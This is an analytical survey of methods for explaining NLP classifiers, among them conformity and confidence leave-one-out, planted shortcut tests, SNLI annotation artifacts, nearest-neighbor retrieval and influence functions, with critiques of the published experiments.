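| Method | SST | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 37.8 | −13.9 |
| Gradient times input | 28.0 | −10.7 |
| Attention | 15.7 | 36.5 |
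| Gradient length | 7.6 | 18.7 |

The two best methods on SST did worse than random masking on SNLI. With RoBERTa, integrated gradients was the best gradient method on SNLI, at 56.7. A good result for conformity on movie reviews would therefore be weak evidence of how well it does on SNLI, even with the same type of network.

Running the test with conformity would be laborious but possible on SST. Each round has to score every word of every training sentence. For 6,920 sentences of roughly 20 words, with a search at each of five layers, that takes about 730,000 neighbor searches. The search would also have to exclude the sentence being scored. Otherwise each training sentence would be its own nearest neighbor at every layer and always vote for its own label.

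### Planted shortcuts

The tests so far infer from the model's behavior which words were important. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) instead built training examples in which the important words were known in advance. They copied sentences from a dataset, inserted one of two artificial tokens at a random position in each, and set the label to class 0 for one token and class 1 for the other. These examples made the training set 20 percent larger.

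Planted tokens can be used to check importance maps only if the network relies on them. The network trained on the mixed data therefore had to reach nearly 100 percent accuracy on new sentences with planted tokens, and a network trained on the original data had to do no better than chance on them. Across nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, the LSTMs trained on mixed data averaged 99.95 percent, and those trained on the original data got 50 percent. Planting the shortcuts lowered accuracy on ordinary SST sentences by only 0.6 points.

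They also planted two harder shortcuts. In one, the token determines the label only if a second special token is present. In the other, the label depends on the order of two tokens. To stop the network from treating every special token as a signal, they scattered single special tokens through ordinary examples without changing the labels. The score is precision, the share of planted tokens among the top one or two words. These are the LSTM results on SST.

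| Method | One token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Gradient length | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

LIME repeatedly hides random sets of words and fits a linear model to the network's outputs. Gradient length, which did much better than occlusion in the 2020 masking test, usually found one token of a pair and missed the other. Gradient times input found the single token every time. Wallace and colleagues used gradient times input as their gradient baseline, so on this kind of network their baseline was stronger than the masking results suggest.

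The results for BERT were the opposite. Gradient times input found the single token in only 29 percent of cases, while gradient length found it in 99 percent. All these figures come from one trained network per setting.

Bastings and colleagues did not test plain leave-one-out with either confidence or conformity scores. In principle it suits the paired shortcuts, because deleting either token breaks the rule and both tokens should therefore score highly.

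*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* rates this kind of test as the most valid of the alternatives it reviews, but adds that a network may behave quite differently on sentences with a planted cue than on ordinary ones. A method that always finds the planted cue may therefore still misjudge the importance of an ordinary word such as "charming".

### Attributions from distances

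If the aim is to explain a neighbor classifier, deleting words and recounting votes is not the only way. One can also explain a continuous function with the same decision boundary, as Bley and colleagues did. The idea is easiest to see with one layer and one neighbor. Let z be the input's hidden vector, a the nearest positive training example and b the nearest negative one. The classifier predicts "positive" when a is closer, so its margin is

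m(z) = ‖z − b‖² − ‖z − a‖² = 2 z · (a − b) + ‖b‖² − ‖a‖²

The squared length of z cancels, so the margin is linear in z as long as a and b remain the nearest examples of their classes. Suppose a = (2, 0), b = (0, 0) and z = (1.5, 1), which gives a margin of 2. If deleting a word moves z to (1.2, 1), the margin falls to 0.8, which means the sentence has moved more than halfway to the boundary. Conformity still gives the word zero importance, because a is still closer and the vote doesn't change.

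For text, each term of this sum corresponds to a coordinate of a hidden vector, but readers want scores for words. To get them, one could measure how deleting each word changes the margin, or multiply the margin's gradient with respect to each word's embedding by that embedding. The second method takes only one backward pass but, like any gradient score, relies on a linear approximation that may be inaccurate.

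DkNN on text also uses 75 neighbors at each of several layers. Summing the layers' margins would not reproduce its decisions exactly, because a large margin at one layer could outweigh small ones at four others. Anyone explaining the summed margin would first have to check how faithfully it matches the vote. Using the sum would also remove the exact zeros and much of the sharpness that made conformity attractive.

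### An experiment on SST

Planting tokens in the training data could settle much of the dispute, because both classifiers can learn to depend on them. Following Bastings and colleagues, one would add 1,384 sentences with planted tokens, about 692 for each label, to SST's 6,920 training sentences. Since each sentence has only 75 neighbors at each layer, all the neighbors of a sentence with a planted token could contain the same token.

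The next step would be to confirm that the softmax and the neighbor vote both reach nearly 100 percent accuracy on new planted sentences, and that both fall to chance in a network trained without such sentences. Researchers would also report how often the two classifiers agree. If both depend on the token, a faithful map of either should rank it first, so it no longer matters which classifier a map explains. Researchers would then count how often conformity leave-one-out, confidence leave-one-out and the gradient rank the token first.

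The design has another advantage for leave-one-out. Deleting the planted token restores the original, real sentence, so the most important deletion in the test doesn't produce an unnatural input.

However, the results would have to be reported separately for sentences where the token contradicts the sentiment and sentences where it agrees. Since the token's label is random, each kind makes up about half the sentences. Where the token contradicts the sentiment, deleting it should change both the softmax prediction and the neighbors' labels, so all deletion methods should find it easily. Where it agrees, the remaining words still support the same label after any one word is deleted, so the neighbors may stay unanimous. Conformity would then give every word a score of zero, and breaking the tie at random would rank the token first in only about one sentence in twenty. Softmax confidence would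 probably still change slightly, but deleting the token might not change it the most.

A single average would hide this, and it could make conformity look unfaithful when the problem is redundancy. We can be sure the token is important only in sentences where it contradicts the text, because in the others the prediction would be the same without it. If all methods found the single token in those sentences, the paired shortcuts would be the better comparison, since gradient times input already fell to 0.76 on one of them.

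With planted versions of all 1,821 test sentences, the standard error of a 90 percent success rate would be about 0.7 points, small enough to detect modest differences. Several training runs would still be necessary, because the standard error does not include variation between trained networks.

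## Known artifact words in natural language inference

SNLI contains unintended cues much like planted tokens. Some words occur mostly with one label, so a network can learn to guess the label from the hypothesis and ignore the premise. Such a pattern, which predicts the label without the reasoning the task is meant to test, is called an annotation artifact. By early 2018, other researchers had listed the words in SNLI that best predict a label, and Wallace and colleagues used the list to compare conformity with confidence. They found that conformity ranked these words higher than confidence did, and took this as a sign that conformity is better at diagnosing a network's biases.

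### How workers' shortcuts became artifacts

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) identified several shortcuts that workers used to write the three hypotheses required for each caption. To write a true hypothesis, workers replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument". To write one that might be true, they added a detail that the caption leaves open, such as "tall", "sad" or a purpose. To write a false one, they used a negation or an activity that rules out the one in the caption.

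One caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. In the entailed hypothesis, there are "at least three people" on the dock. In the neutral one, she sells the sticks to help provide for her family, and in the contradiction, she is not taking money for them.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) say in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* that the word "sleeping" became popular because the captions mostly describe activities. A sleeping person can't be doing most of those things, so the word contradicts almost any caption. "Cat" is probably common because many of the photographs show dogs.

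The sample captions in the instructions may have encouraged these habits. The true caption used the words "animals" and "outdoors", and the one that might be true included a purpose, "to catch a stick". Bowman and colleagues warned workers not to reuse the same sentence for many captions, but a worker could follow that rule and still describe someone as sleeping in every false caption.

Hypothesis length also predicts the label. Half of all hypotheses with at least twelve tokens are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments, possibly because workers often made true sentences by cutting words from the caption. Leave-one-out can't highlight length, because it isn't a property of any one word. Length may even add noise to the scores, because every deletion makes a neutral hypothesis slightly shorter and so slightly more like an entailment.

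### Classifying without the premise

Both groups trained classifiers to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. The label describes how the hypothesis relates to the premise, so without artifacts such a classifier should do little better than always choosing the most common class. The table shows accuracy in percent. MultiNLI is a later dataset whose workers also wrote hypotheses to fit given labels, but for premises from sources such as fiction, letters and telephone calls.

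| Classifier | Dataset | Hypothesis only | Most common class |
|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | SNLI | 67.0 | 34.3 |
| InferSent | SNLI | 69.0 | 34.3 |
| fastText | MultiNLI | 53.9 | 35.4 |
| InferSent | MultiNLI | 55.5 | 35.5 |

FastText is a simple classifier that uses only the words and pairs of adjacent words in a text. The SNLI classifier of Wallace and colleagues follows the design of InferSent, a BiLSTM. It reached 81.2 percent accuracy when given both the premise and the hypothesis, so the premise adds much less than one would hope.

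Poliak and colleagues tested ten datasets. A model given only the hypothesis was more accurate than always guessing the most common class on six of them, by the widest margin on SNLI.

### Finding the words

A hypothesis-only classifier shows that there are artifacts but not what they are. Gururangan and colleagues found the words with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often a word and a class occur together than they would if they were unrelated:

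PMI(word, class) = log [ p(word, class) / (p(word) × p(class)) ]

The pointwise mutual information (PMI) between a word and a class is the logarithm of p(class | word) / p(class). It is 0 if the word is as common in that class as in the others, and positive if it is more common there. With three equally common classes, a word that occurs only in contradictions has a PMI of log 3, or about 1.10, with the contradiction class.

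A rare word can reach that maximum by accident, so they added 100 to every count. Suppose a word occurs five times, always in contradictions. Its counts become 105, 100 and 100, and its PMI falls to 0.03. A word that occurs 2,000 times, always in contradictions, still has a PMI of 1.01.

A more recent method, from Román Jaimes (2025) in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, scores pairs of words. It multiplies the unsmoothed PMI by the logarithm of how often the pair occurs with the label, which also keeps rare accidents off the list. The top pair for contradiction is "nobody is", which occurs 1,784 times in SNLI's training data, always in contradictions. "Is sleeping" occurs 3,737 times, 86 percent of them in contradictions. The top pair for neutral is "tall human", which occurs 587 times, with the share in neutral hypotheses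 rounding to 100 percent. People rarely write "tall human", so this may be the habit of a few workers.

Gururangan and colleagues point out that even the words that best predict a label are fairly rare. "Sleeping" occurs in 3.2 percent of contradictions and "tv" in 0.4 percent. An accuracy of 67 percent must therefore come from many cues, and a test that uses only the top few words covers a small part of the problem.

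### Where conformity and confidence rank the words

Wallace and colleagues took as artifacts the five words with the highest PMI in each class. For each artifact, they collected the validation hypotheses in that class containing it, scored every word in them by both kinds of leave-one-out, and ranked the words from most important (1) to least. The table gives each artifact's average rank, and the last column shows how many places higher it ranks under conformity.

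| Label | Artifact | Conformity | Confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | outdoors | 2.93 | 3.26 | 0.33 |
| | least | 2.22 | 4.41 | 2.19 |
| | instrument | 3.57 | 4.47 | 0.90 |
| | outside | 4.08 | 4.80 | 0.72 |
| | animal | 2.00 | 4.73 | 2.73 |
| Neutral | tall | 1.09 | 2.61 | 1.52 |
| | first | 2.14 | 2.99 | 0.85 |
| | competition | 2.33 | 5.56 | 3.23 |
| | sad | 1.39 | 1.79 | 0.40 |
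| | favorite | 1.69 | 3.89 | 2.20 |
| Contradiction | nobody | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| | sleeping | 1.64 | 2.34 | 0.70 |
| | no | 2.53 | 5.74 | 3.21 |
| | tv | 1.92 | 3.74 | 1.82 |
| | cat | 1.42 | 3.62 | 2.20 |

Conformity ranks fourteen of the fifteen words higher than confidence does, and the two methods tie on "nobody", which both always rank first. The average rank across the fifteen words is 2.1 by conformity and 3.7 by confidence. Such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be luck, even though some words' averages must rest on few examples. For example, if "tv" is as rare in the validation set as in training, its average covers only about a dozen contradictions.

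Confidence ranks "no" and "competition" surprisingly low. If the ranking covers only the hypothesis, which averages 8.3 tokens, a random order would give an average rank of about 4.7, and confidence places both words clearly lower in importance than that. Wallace and colleagues interpret such ranks as a failure to detect the artifact. But the confidence score is by definition the effect of deleting the word on the softmax, so a low rank for "no" means that other single deletions usually lower the probability of contradiction more. The word "no" may still keep a sentence among contradictions in the hidden layers, as conformity suggests. Whether that counts as a bias of the deployed classifier depends on which of the two classifiers one wants to explain.

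As in the test with "terribly", ties at zero could make conformity look better than it is. That would happen here if the software gives every tied word the best rank in the tie. This is not a concern for "nobody", because confidence also ranks it first and rarely produces ties.

### The published saliency maps

They also published maps of single examples. In one, the premise describes two dogs at the edge of the ocean, and the hypothesis is "the pets are sleeping on the grass". The network correctly predicts contradiction, and conformity gives nearly all the importance to "sleeping". Wallace and colleagues object that the other words also matter, because replacing "pets" with "people" could make the label neutral.

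Dogs standing in the waves are not asleep, so "sleeping" is good evidence of contradiction, and its importance alone does not indicate bias. The low conformity score without it looks more suspicious. The remaining sentence, "the pets are on the grass", still conflicts with a premise set in the ocean, so if the network compared the two places, the example should still have contradictions among its neighbors.

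In the other example, the premise describes a man in a blue shirt. The network correctly predicts entailment for "a man is wearing a blue shirt", but it also wrongly predicts entailment for "a man is wearing a black shirt". For both hypotheses, conformity highlights "wearing" instead of the color, and Wallace and colleagues say that this diagnoses the failure.

The network gave the same label to blue and black, which already shows most of the problem. The maps also attribute the label to "wearing", but deletion is a poor way to establish that. Deleting "wearing" leaves "a man is a black shirt", which is nonsense, so the sentence's neighbors may change because it is strange. We would also expect a low score for "black" from a good network. Deleting that word leaves "a man is wearing a shirt", which follows from the premise, so support for entailment should not fall.

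For comparison, Wallace and colleagues include a randomly chosen example in which "swims" and "pool" support a prediction of contradiction. Román Jaimes found that 83 percent of the 1,844 hypotheses with "swimming in" are contradictions, so this example probably contains an artifact too. This shows how hard it is to tell a biased map from an unbiased one by looking.

### Whether the network relies on these words

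The fifteen words come from dataset statistics. The ranks show that conformity is better at diagnosing bias only if this network depends on those words, and the experiment doesn't establish that separately.

There is good indirect evidence that models use artifact words even when they also see the premise. Gururangan and colleagues split SNLI's test set into easy examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. Three strong networks of the time, trained on both sentences, scored 92.4 to 93.4 percent on the easy examples but only 69.4 to 72.7 percent on the hard ones. *HypoNLI* (2020) reports a larger gap for InferSent, which scored over 95 percent on easy examples and under 60 percent on those that go against the bias.

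Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, object that success without the premise shows only that a network could ignore the premise. They chose SNLI examples likely to contain artifacts and rewrote each premise to change the label without changing the hypothesis. For example, they moved a girl with an ox from a green field to the Sahara, which made a hypothesis about riding in a desert true. A network that relied only on the hypothesis would give its old answer, which would now be wrong.

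RoBERTa, trained on ordinary SNLI, gave these percentages of correct answers, with fifty examples for each change of label:

| Original label | Now entailment | Now neutral | Now contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76 | 76 |
| Neutral | 42 | – | 78 |
| Contradiction | 90 | 78 | – |

The average is 73 percent, compared with 91 percent on the normal test set. Srikanth and Rudinger describe the results as consistently above 70 percent, but one is 42 percent. Even so, RoBERTa used the premise most of the time. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covers more tasks and datasets and finds that networks trained on full inputs may still rely on the shortcut, depending on the task and data.

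A BiLSTM from 2018 probably relies on artifacts more than RoBERTa does, so I think Wallace and colleagues were right to suspect that theirs did. But a network can rely on "sleeping" for one pair and compare the sentences properly for the next, and an average rank combines both cases.

### Repairing the experiment

Edited premises would make it possible to separate the two cases. Román Jaimes had a language model make small changes to premises while leaving the hypotheses unchanged, and kept only the edits that two language-model judges approved. ELECTRA-Small, an ordinary small transformer, was right on 81.6 percent of the resulting validation examples but got both members of a pair right only 63.5 percent of the time.

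Researchers could run the 2018 network on such pairs and group them by its answers. If it predicts contradiction for both premises, the hypothesis is deciding the label. If it gets both right, it must be using the premise. "Sleeping" might rank high in both groups, because it is also good evidence when the network compares somebody asleep with somebody awake. The importance of the premise words should distinguish the groups. If the network decides from the hypothesis alone, deleting premise words should change little, and a good method would give them little of the total importance.

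A second test would compare word rankings before and after retraining. Román Jaimes fine-tuned the same transformer on a mixture of edited pairs and ordinary examples, which raised the share of pairs with two correct answers from 63.5 to 81.0 percent and lowered accuracy on ordinary examples by only one point. If the same training worked on a BiLSTM, the original and retrained networks would be similar but differ in how much they rely on artifacts. A method that detects the bias should rank the artifact words lower in the retrained network.

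The experiment also needs control words. Ranks within a sentence always add up to the same total, so when conformity moves one word up, others must move down. Those are probably words like "a" and "is", which often score exactly zero. Most of the artifacts are nouns and adjectives, and conformity might raise any noun or adjective in the same way. Suitable controls would be equally common with all three labels and match the artifacts in part of speech, frequency and sentence length. The artifacts rise by about 1.5 places on average. If the controls rose as much, the table would show that conformity favors content words, but it would not be evidence about bias.

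The table omits gradient saliency, although Wallace and colleagues included it in their experiments on movie reviews. The same gradient score found single planted tokens every time in the LSTM that Bastings and colleagues trained on SST, so it might do as well as conformity on SNLI's artifacts. It also needs the least computation of the three methods, at one backward pass per example.

### Hypotheses written by language models

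Researchers often have language models write their datasets, and these datasets contain similar artifacts. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave SNLI's instructions to three 2023 models, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral, and had each write hypotheses for a third of the training captions. They then trained BERT on the hypotheses alone. Its accuracy was 86 to 96 percent on the models' hypotheses and 72 percent on human-written ones.

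The models repeated phrases far more than the workers did. GPT-4 used "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in a dataset with about 44,500 contradictions, and Mistral used "sitting on a bench" about as often. A simple classifier with only ten words as features exceeded 60 percent accuracy on each model's data, but on SNLI it barely beat always guessing the most common class.

Some artifacts in human-written hypotheses also appear in hypotheses written by models. BERT trained on human hypotheses correctly classified 88 percent of GPT-4's, a higher accuracy than it had on human ones. GPT-4 may have seen SNLI in training, but its hypotheses shared few words with the human ones for the same captions, so it probably did not copy them. Proebsting and Poliak used a single prompt and did not filter the output, so a more careful procedure could produce better data.

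Such datasets would be good for repeating the conformity experiment, because a few words predict the label so well that a network trained on the data would almost certainly learn to rely on them.

Papers introducing newer datasets sometimes claim that the data are free of artifacts. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which tests knowledge of Southeast Asian cultures, reports that two language models scored 21 to 29 percent without the premise, below the 33.3 percent expected from guessing. These are F1 scores, however, and a model that always gave the same answer would get an average F1 of about 17 percent on three equally common classes. A score below 33.3 may therefore mean only that the models favored one label when they had no premise. A classifier also needs training on the dataset's own hypotheses, as in the 2018 studies, to learn which words predict the label.

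## Retrieved neighbors as evidence of spurious cues

Conformity uses only the neighbors' labels, not their text. Someone who read the neighbors of a positive review might notice that most of them mention the same director, which would suggest a spurious cue that can't be identified from the label counts.

Wallace and colleagues argue that the closest training examples influence a network's prediction, so showing them to people can explain the prediction by analogy. Papernot and McDaniel had retrieved images that made sense to people, but Wallace and colleagues found no interpretable neighbors for either SST or SNLI. They report this in one sentence, without saying how many neighbors they read or what they would have counted as interpretable, so it is hard to tell how thoroughly they looked.

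### Color words and "not"

Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, had more success on natural language inference with BERT and RoBERTa. They represent each sentence pair by the last-layer vector of the special token at its start, which worked better than averaging over all tokens. They then rescale every coordinate to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the training set, so that coordinates with a wide range don't dominate the distances. Closer neighbors count for more in the vote:

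weight of neighbor i = exp(−dᵢ / T) / Σ exp(−dⱼ / T)

Here dᵢ is the squared distance to neighbor i, and the sum runs over the k nearest neighbors. The smaller the temperature T, the more the vote depends on the closest neighbors. Conformity instead counts the nearest neighbor and the seventy-fifth equally.

Rajani and colleagues trained BERT on only 1,666 SNLI examples. The resulting model misclassified a pair in which the premise describes a man in a white shirt and an orange shirt jumping into the air, and the hypothesis says that his feet "are not touching the ground". The correct label is entailment, but BERT predicted contradiction. The pair's four nearest neighbors were all contradictions and all mentioned colors, as in one about a purple dress with black boots. Rajani and colleagues suspected that BERT had learned to associate color words with contradiction.

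Rajani and colleagues also trained BERT with counterfactual augmentation, using 8,330 examples that included versions of the originals that crowd workers had minimally edited to change the label. BERT now classified the jumping man correctly, but its prediction on another example changed from "neutral", which was correct, to "contradiction". The hypothesis in that example is that one man is dressed up for a night out "while the other is not". All four of the example's new neighbors contain "not", and three are contradictions. Rajani and colleagues concluded that augmentation had weakened one spurious cue and introduced another.

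They checked both suspicions with LIME, which gave high weight to the color words in the first example and to "not" in the second. LIME is a useful independent check because it works on the input alone, but they report it for only these two predictions.

They also report that "not" occurs "approximately 37% and 60% of times" in the original and augmented training data. Taken literally, this means that more than a third of the original examples contain "not", which is hard to believe when even SNLI's best-known artifact words are rare. The figures would make more sense as the percentage of examples containing "not" that are labeled contradiction. With three labels, 37 percent would mean almost no association with that label, and 60 percent would mean a strong one.

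The best evidence for the second cue is that BERT's accuracy on entailment examples with a negation was 10 percent lower after augmentation. If each network was tested on its own test set, some of that drop may have another cause, because BERT's overall accuracy was 75.7 percent on the original test set and 70.5 percent on the augmented one.

### When four neighbors share a word

Four neighbors that share a word are weak evidence of a spurious cue if the word is common throughout the training set. SNLI's captions, for example, often mention the color of people's clothes. Suppose that 40 percent of training examples mention a color. Four examples drawn at random would all mention one only 2.6 percent of the time, but this figure applies only if the reader chose to check for colors before seeing the neighbors. If the reader would have noticed any of 20 independent patterns, each as common as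 color, at least one of them would appear in all four examples about 40 percent of the time.

Neighbors are also chosen for their similarity to the input. The misclassified premise describes two colored shirts, so a network that grouped sentences by topic would retrieve other descriptions of clothes even if color had no effect on the label. That all four neighbors are contradictions is weak evidence too, since last-layer neighbors usually share the predicted label.

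Another reason to doubt the link with color is that in three of the four neighbors, the colors appear only in the premise. Each SNLI caption has one hypothesis per label, so in the full corpus a word in the premise occurs about equally often with every label. A sample of 1,666 examples could still be unbalanced by chance, and BERT could have learned that imbalance. Counting the color words under each label would show whether it exists.

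One can also easily check the neighbors against a base rate by retrieving more of them, say 16, and comparing the share that mention a color with the share among all training examples that have the same label. If 40 percent of those training examples mention a color, we would expect six or seven of the neighbors to do so, and 12 or more would do so by chance only about 0.5 percent of the time. If the neighbors of correctly classified inputs that mention colors do so just as often as the neighbors of the misclassified inputs, color doesn't explain the errors. Finally, one can remove the colors from the misclassified inputs and see whether the predictions change.

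The published neighbors show that a short list can easily mislead. After augmentation, the jumping man's four nearest neighbors all contain a negation and are labeled entailment, so a reader would conclude that BERT associates negation with entailment. The list for the man dressed up for a night out, retrieved from the same network, suggests the opposite. Across both lists, five of the eight neighbors are entailments.

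Neighbors with different labels provide a better contrast. Chan, Amini and El-Assady (2023), in *Which Spurious Correlations Impact Reasoning in NLI Models?*, built a dashboard that starts from an SNLI example that was hard for RoBERTa to learn during training and whose closest neighbors have a different label. To avoid mislabeled examples, they kept only those with several annotators and at least 75 percent agreement. The dashboard shows the closest neighbors with a different label beside the closest with the same label, so the user can look for a feature that the example shares with the first group but that doesn't determine the label.

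In one case, the premise describes a man wearing "only red pants", and the hypothesis gives him a black shirt. The word "only" makes this a contradiction, but RoBERTa predicted neutral. Chan and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to treat any hypothesis that adds a detail as neutral, which is right for most SNLI hypotheses that do this. They found such patterns by using the dashboard themselves and didn't measure how often each pattern causes errors.

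### What neighbor labels can do

Rajani and colleagues also tested whether the retrieved examples matter to training. They counted how often each training example was among the 16 nearest neighbors of the others, removed the 10 percent retrieved most often, and retrained BERT. Accuracy fell by 4.6 percent, compared with 1.2 percent after removing a random 10 percent. Removing 30 percent lowered accuracy by another 6 percent, compared with 4 percent for random removal.

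They take this to confirm that a specific prediction depends on its neighbors, but the test removed examples that are neighbors of many inputs, so it shows that these examples are useful for training in general. Removing similar examples together may also do more damage than random removal, which usually leaves close substitutes for the removed examples in the training set.

Their result on mislabeled examples is more convincing. They deliberately mislabeled 10 percent of the 1,666 training examples. Then they ran BERT on separate examples and flagged the nearest training neighbor as suspect whenever its label differed from BERT's prediction. Precision was 0.84 and recall 0.73, averaged over three training runs. These figures imply that they flagged about 145 examples, of which about 122 were mislabeled. Finding as many by ranking the training examples by loss required going through about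 65 percent of the data, or nearly 1,100 examples.

The method probably works because BERT hadn't memorized the wrong labels. A mislabeled contradiction is still close to other contradictions in the hidden layer, so its label conflicts with the predictions for its neighbors. Finding the conflict doesn't require interpreting the text, but a person should still confirm each error.

Rajani and colleagues further claim that the neighbor vote is more robust to spurious cues than the softmax. They used the vote only when softmax confidence fell below a threshold, and tested the combination on HANS, a dataset in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. A network that treats such overlap as a sign of entailment fails on the half of HANS where the premise does not entail the hypothesis. That half contains three kinds of examples. The vote raised BERT's accuracy from 23.3 to 25.4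 percent on one kind and from 18.2 to 24.6 percent on another, and left it unchanged on the third. But BERT's accuracy on all of HANS stayed at 52.4 percent, so the vote must have lowered accuracy on the entailment half by about as much, mostly by shifting predictions from entailment to non-entailment.

### Similar examples and influential examples

To say that a training example caused a prediction is to say that the prediction would change if the network had trained without it. Influence functions estimate this change without retraining. The influence of training example i on a test prediction is

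∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(i)

where L is the loss, the gradients are with respect to the network's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A positive value means that removing the example should lower the network's confidence in its prediction.

A simplified case shows how this differs from similarity. If we ignore H and consider only the last layer, the gradient for each example is its prediction error multiplied by its hidden vector h. The influence then becomes

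(error on test · error on i) × (h of test · h of i)

The first factor is close to zero if the network already fits example i almost perfectly. The second measures similarity, much as a neighbor search does. A very close neighbor can therefore have almost no influence, and an example with a large error can strongly influence many predictions.

*An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues, 2021) compared the two approaches using BERT. The similarity and influence rankings of training examples were only modestly correlated, and the standard influence function did tend to favor the same high-loss examples for every test input. For 50 test inputs, Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues removed the top-ranked training examples, retrained, and measured how far the probability of the original prediction fell. The first two columns of the table below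 show the average fall after removing 500 examples. The last column, explained below, shows the average word overlap in the top-ranked example for misclassified HANS inputs.

| Ranking | SST | MultiNLI | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.021 | 0.029 | 0.40 |
| Nearest by straight-line distance | 0.540 | 0.266 | 0.56 |
| Nearest by cosine similarity | 0.430 | 0.306 | 0.56 |
| Influence function | 0.526 | 0.407 | 0.43 |
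| Normalized influence function | 0.537 | 0.347 | 0.55 |

Removing the 500 nearest neighbors lowered the probability about as much as removing the 500 most influential examples on SST, and somewhat less on MultiNLI. A stricter control would have removed random examples with the predicted label, since most of the neighbors probably have that label. The effects were much smaller when only 50 examples were removed. On SST, removing the 50 nearest by straight-line distance lowered the probability by 0.028, the same as removing 50 at random. Reading four neighbors therefore doesn't show that those four are responsible for the prediction.

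The overlap column includes the controls that the color example lacked. The inputs are HANS examples that BERT wrongly classified as entailment, presumably because their premises and hypotheses overlap. Word overlap is 40 percent in a random training example and 56 percent in BERT's nearest neighbor. Pezeshkpour and colleagues also searched with sentence-BERT, a general-purpose encoder that they had not trained on the task, and the nearest neighbors it found had an overlap of only 38 or 39 percent. So BERT had learned to place sentence pairs with high overlap near each other, and a person could have discovered this by looking at the neighbors BERT retrieved.

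Similarity is also much faster to compute. Influence functions over BERT's top five layers would take an estimated six days for SST's 1,821 test sentences, compared with 0.2 seconds for similarity. But influence functions restricted to the last layer take less than a hundredth of a second per sentence, so speed alone isn't a reason to avoid them.

In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) ran an experiment similar to conformity leave-one-out. They scored the words of an input by gradient times embedding, deleted one word, and counted how many of the ten most influential training examples (out of 10,000) stayed in the top ten. The table gives the average percentage that stayed.

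| Deleted word | Sentiment | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Most supportive of the prediction | 65.2 | 46.0 |
| Median score | 84.2 | 79.3 |
| Most opposed to the prediction | 75.6 | 33.0 |

For sentiment, deleting the most supportive word changed the list most, as expected if both methods describe the same reasoning. For inference, deleting the most opposed word changed it most. Han and colleagues conclude that word scores suit sentiment better than inference, where the label often depends on several words together. However, the influence estimates could also be at fault, and the inference results come from only 30 HANS examples.

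They also developed a way to measure a suspected cue over the whole training set rather than a handful of examples. For each test input, they plot every training example's word overlap against its influence and fit a quadratic curve. The quadratic coefficient is large and positive if examples with strong influence, in either direction, tend to have high overlap. It averaged 0.0033 for HANS inputs and 0.00065 for ordinary MultiNLI inputs.

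But the average was practically the same whether or not BERT predicted entailment. Han and colleagues infer that BERT detected the overlap even when it didn't predict entailment, which may be right. The similar averages also mean that the coefficient can't show which predictions depended on the overlap. They acknowledge that finding a cue in influential examples is necessary but not sufficient evidence that the network used it.

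The more recent *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* similarly presents its retrieved training texts only as texts that the model represents as similar to its output, and explicitly makes no claim that they influenced that output. Influence estimates need checking too. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested three versions of these estimates by retraining GPT-2-style language models on controlled splits of the data. The examples ranked as influential were relevant on average, but they didn't always contain the linguistic pattern or fact in question, so reading them may not reveal why they matter.

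### Highlighting words in the retrieved examples

A retrieved review may be hundreds of words long, with no indication of which part matters. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021) therefore combine retrieval with word scores. They call this training-feature attribution. They rank the training examples for a test input by similarity or influence and take the top and bottom 10 percent. Then they compute the gradient of each example's ranking score with respect to its words, pick the highest-scoring word from each example, and list the most common ones.

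Another version trains a logistic regression to distinguish the highest-ranked examples from the lowest-ranked ones by their words. This accounts for base rates, because a word that is equally common in both groups gets little weight.

They tested the method on IMDB film reviews that contain a numerical rating such as "8/10". BERT used these ratings. Replacing them with the opposite extreme changed 38 percent of the predictions, although deleting them changed only 9 percent. The first column below shows how often a number from 1 to 10 was among the top five words. The second column, for HANS, shows how often the top word in the retrieved example occurred in both premise and hypothesis. All figures are percentages.

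| Method | Rating found | Overlapping word found |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.7 | 16.7 |
| Integrated gradients on the test input | 78.0 | – |
| Neighbors and gradient | 84.0 | 71.6 |
| Neighbors and integrated gradients | 53.0 | 80.9 |
| Neighbors and logistic regression | 99.0 | – |
| Normalized influence and gradient | 98.0 | 37.9 |
| Normalized influence and integrated gradients | 78.0 | 39.5 |
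| Normalized influence and logistic regression | 48.0 | – |

Neighbors gave the best results on both ratings and overlap, but with different ways of scoring words, so someone looking for an unknown cue wouldn't know which combination to choose. With integrated gradients, adding neighbors made the search for ratings worse than scoring the test review directly. The 99 percent figure should also be read with caution, because deleting the rating rarely changed the prediction. The method reliably shows that BERT uses ratings overall, but it also lists them for many reviews in which the other words would have been enough for the same prediction.

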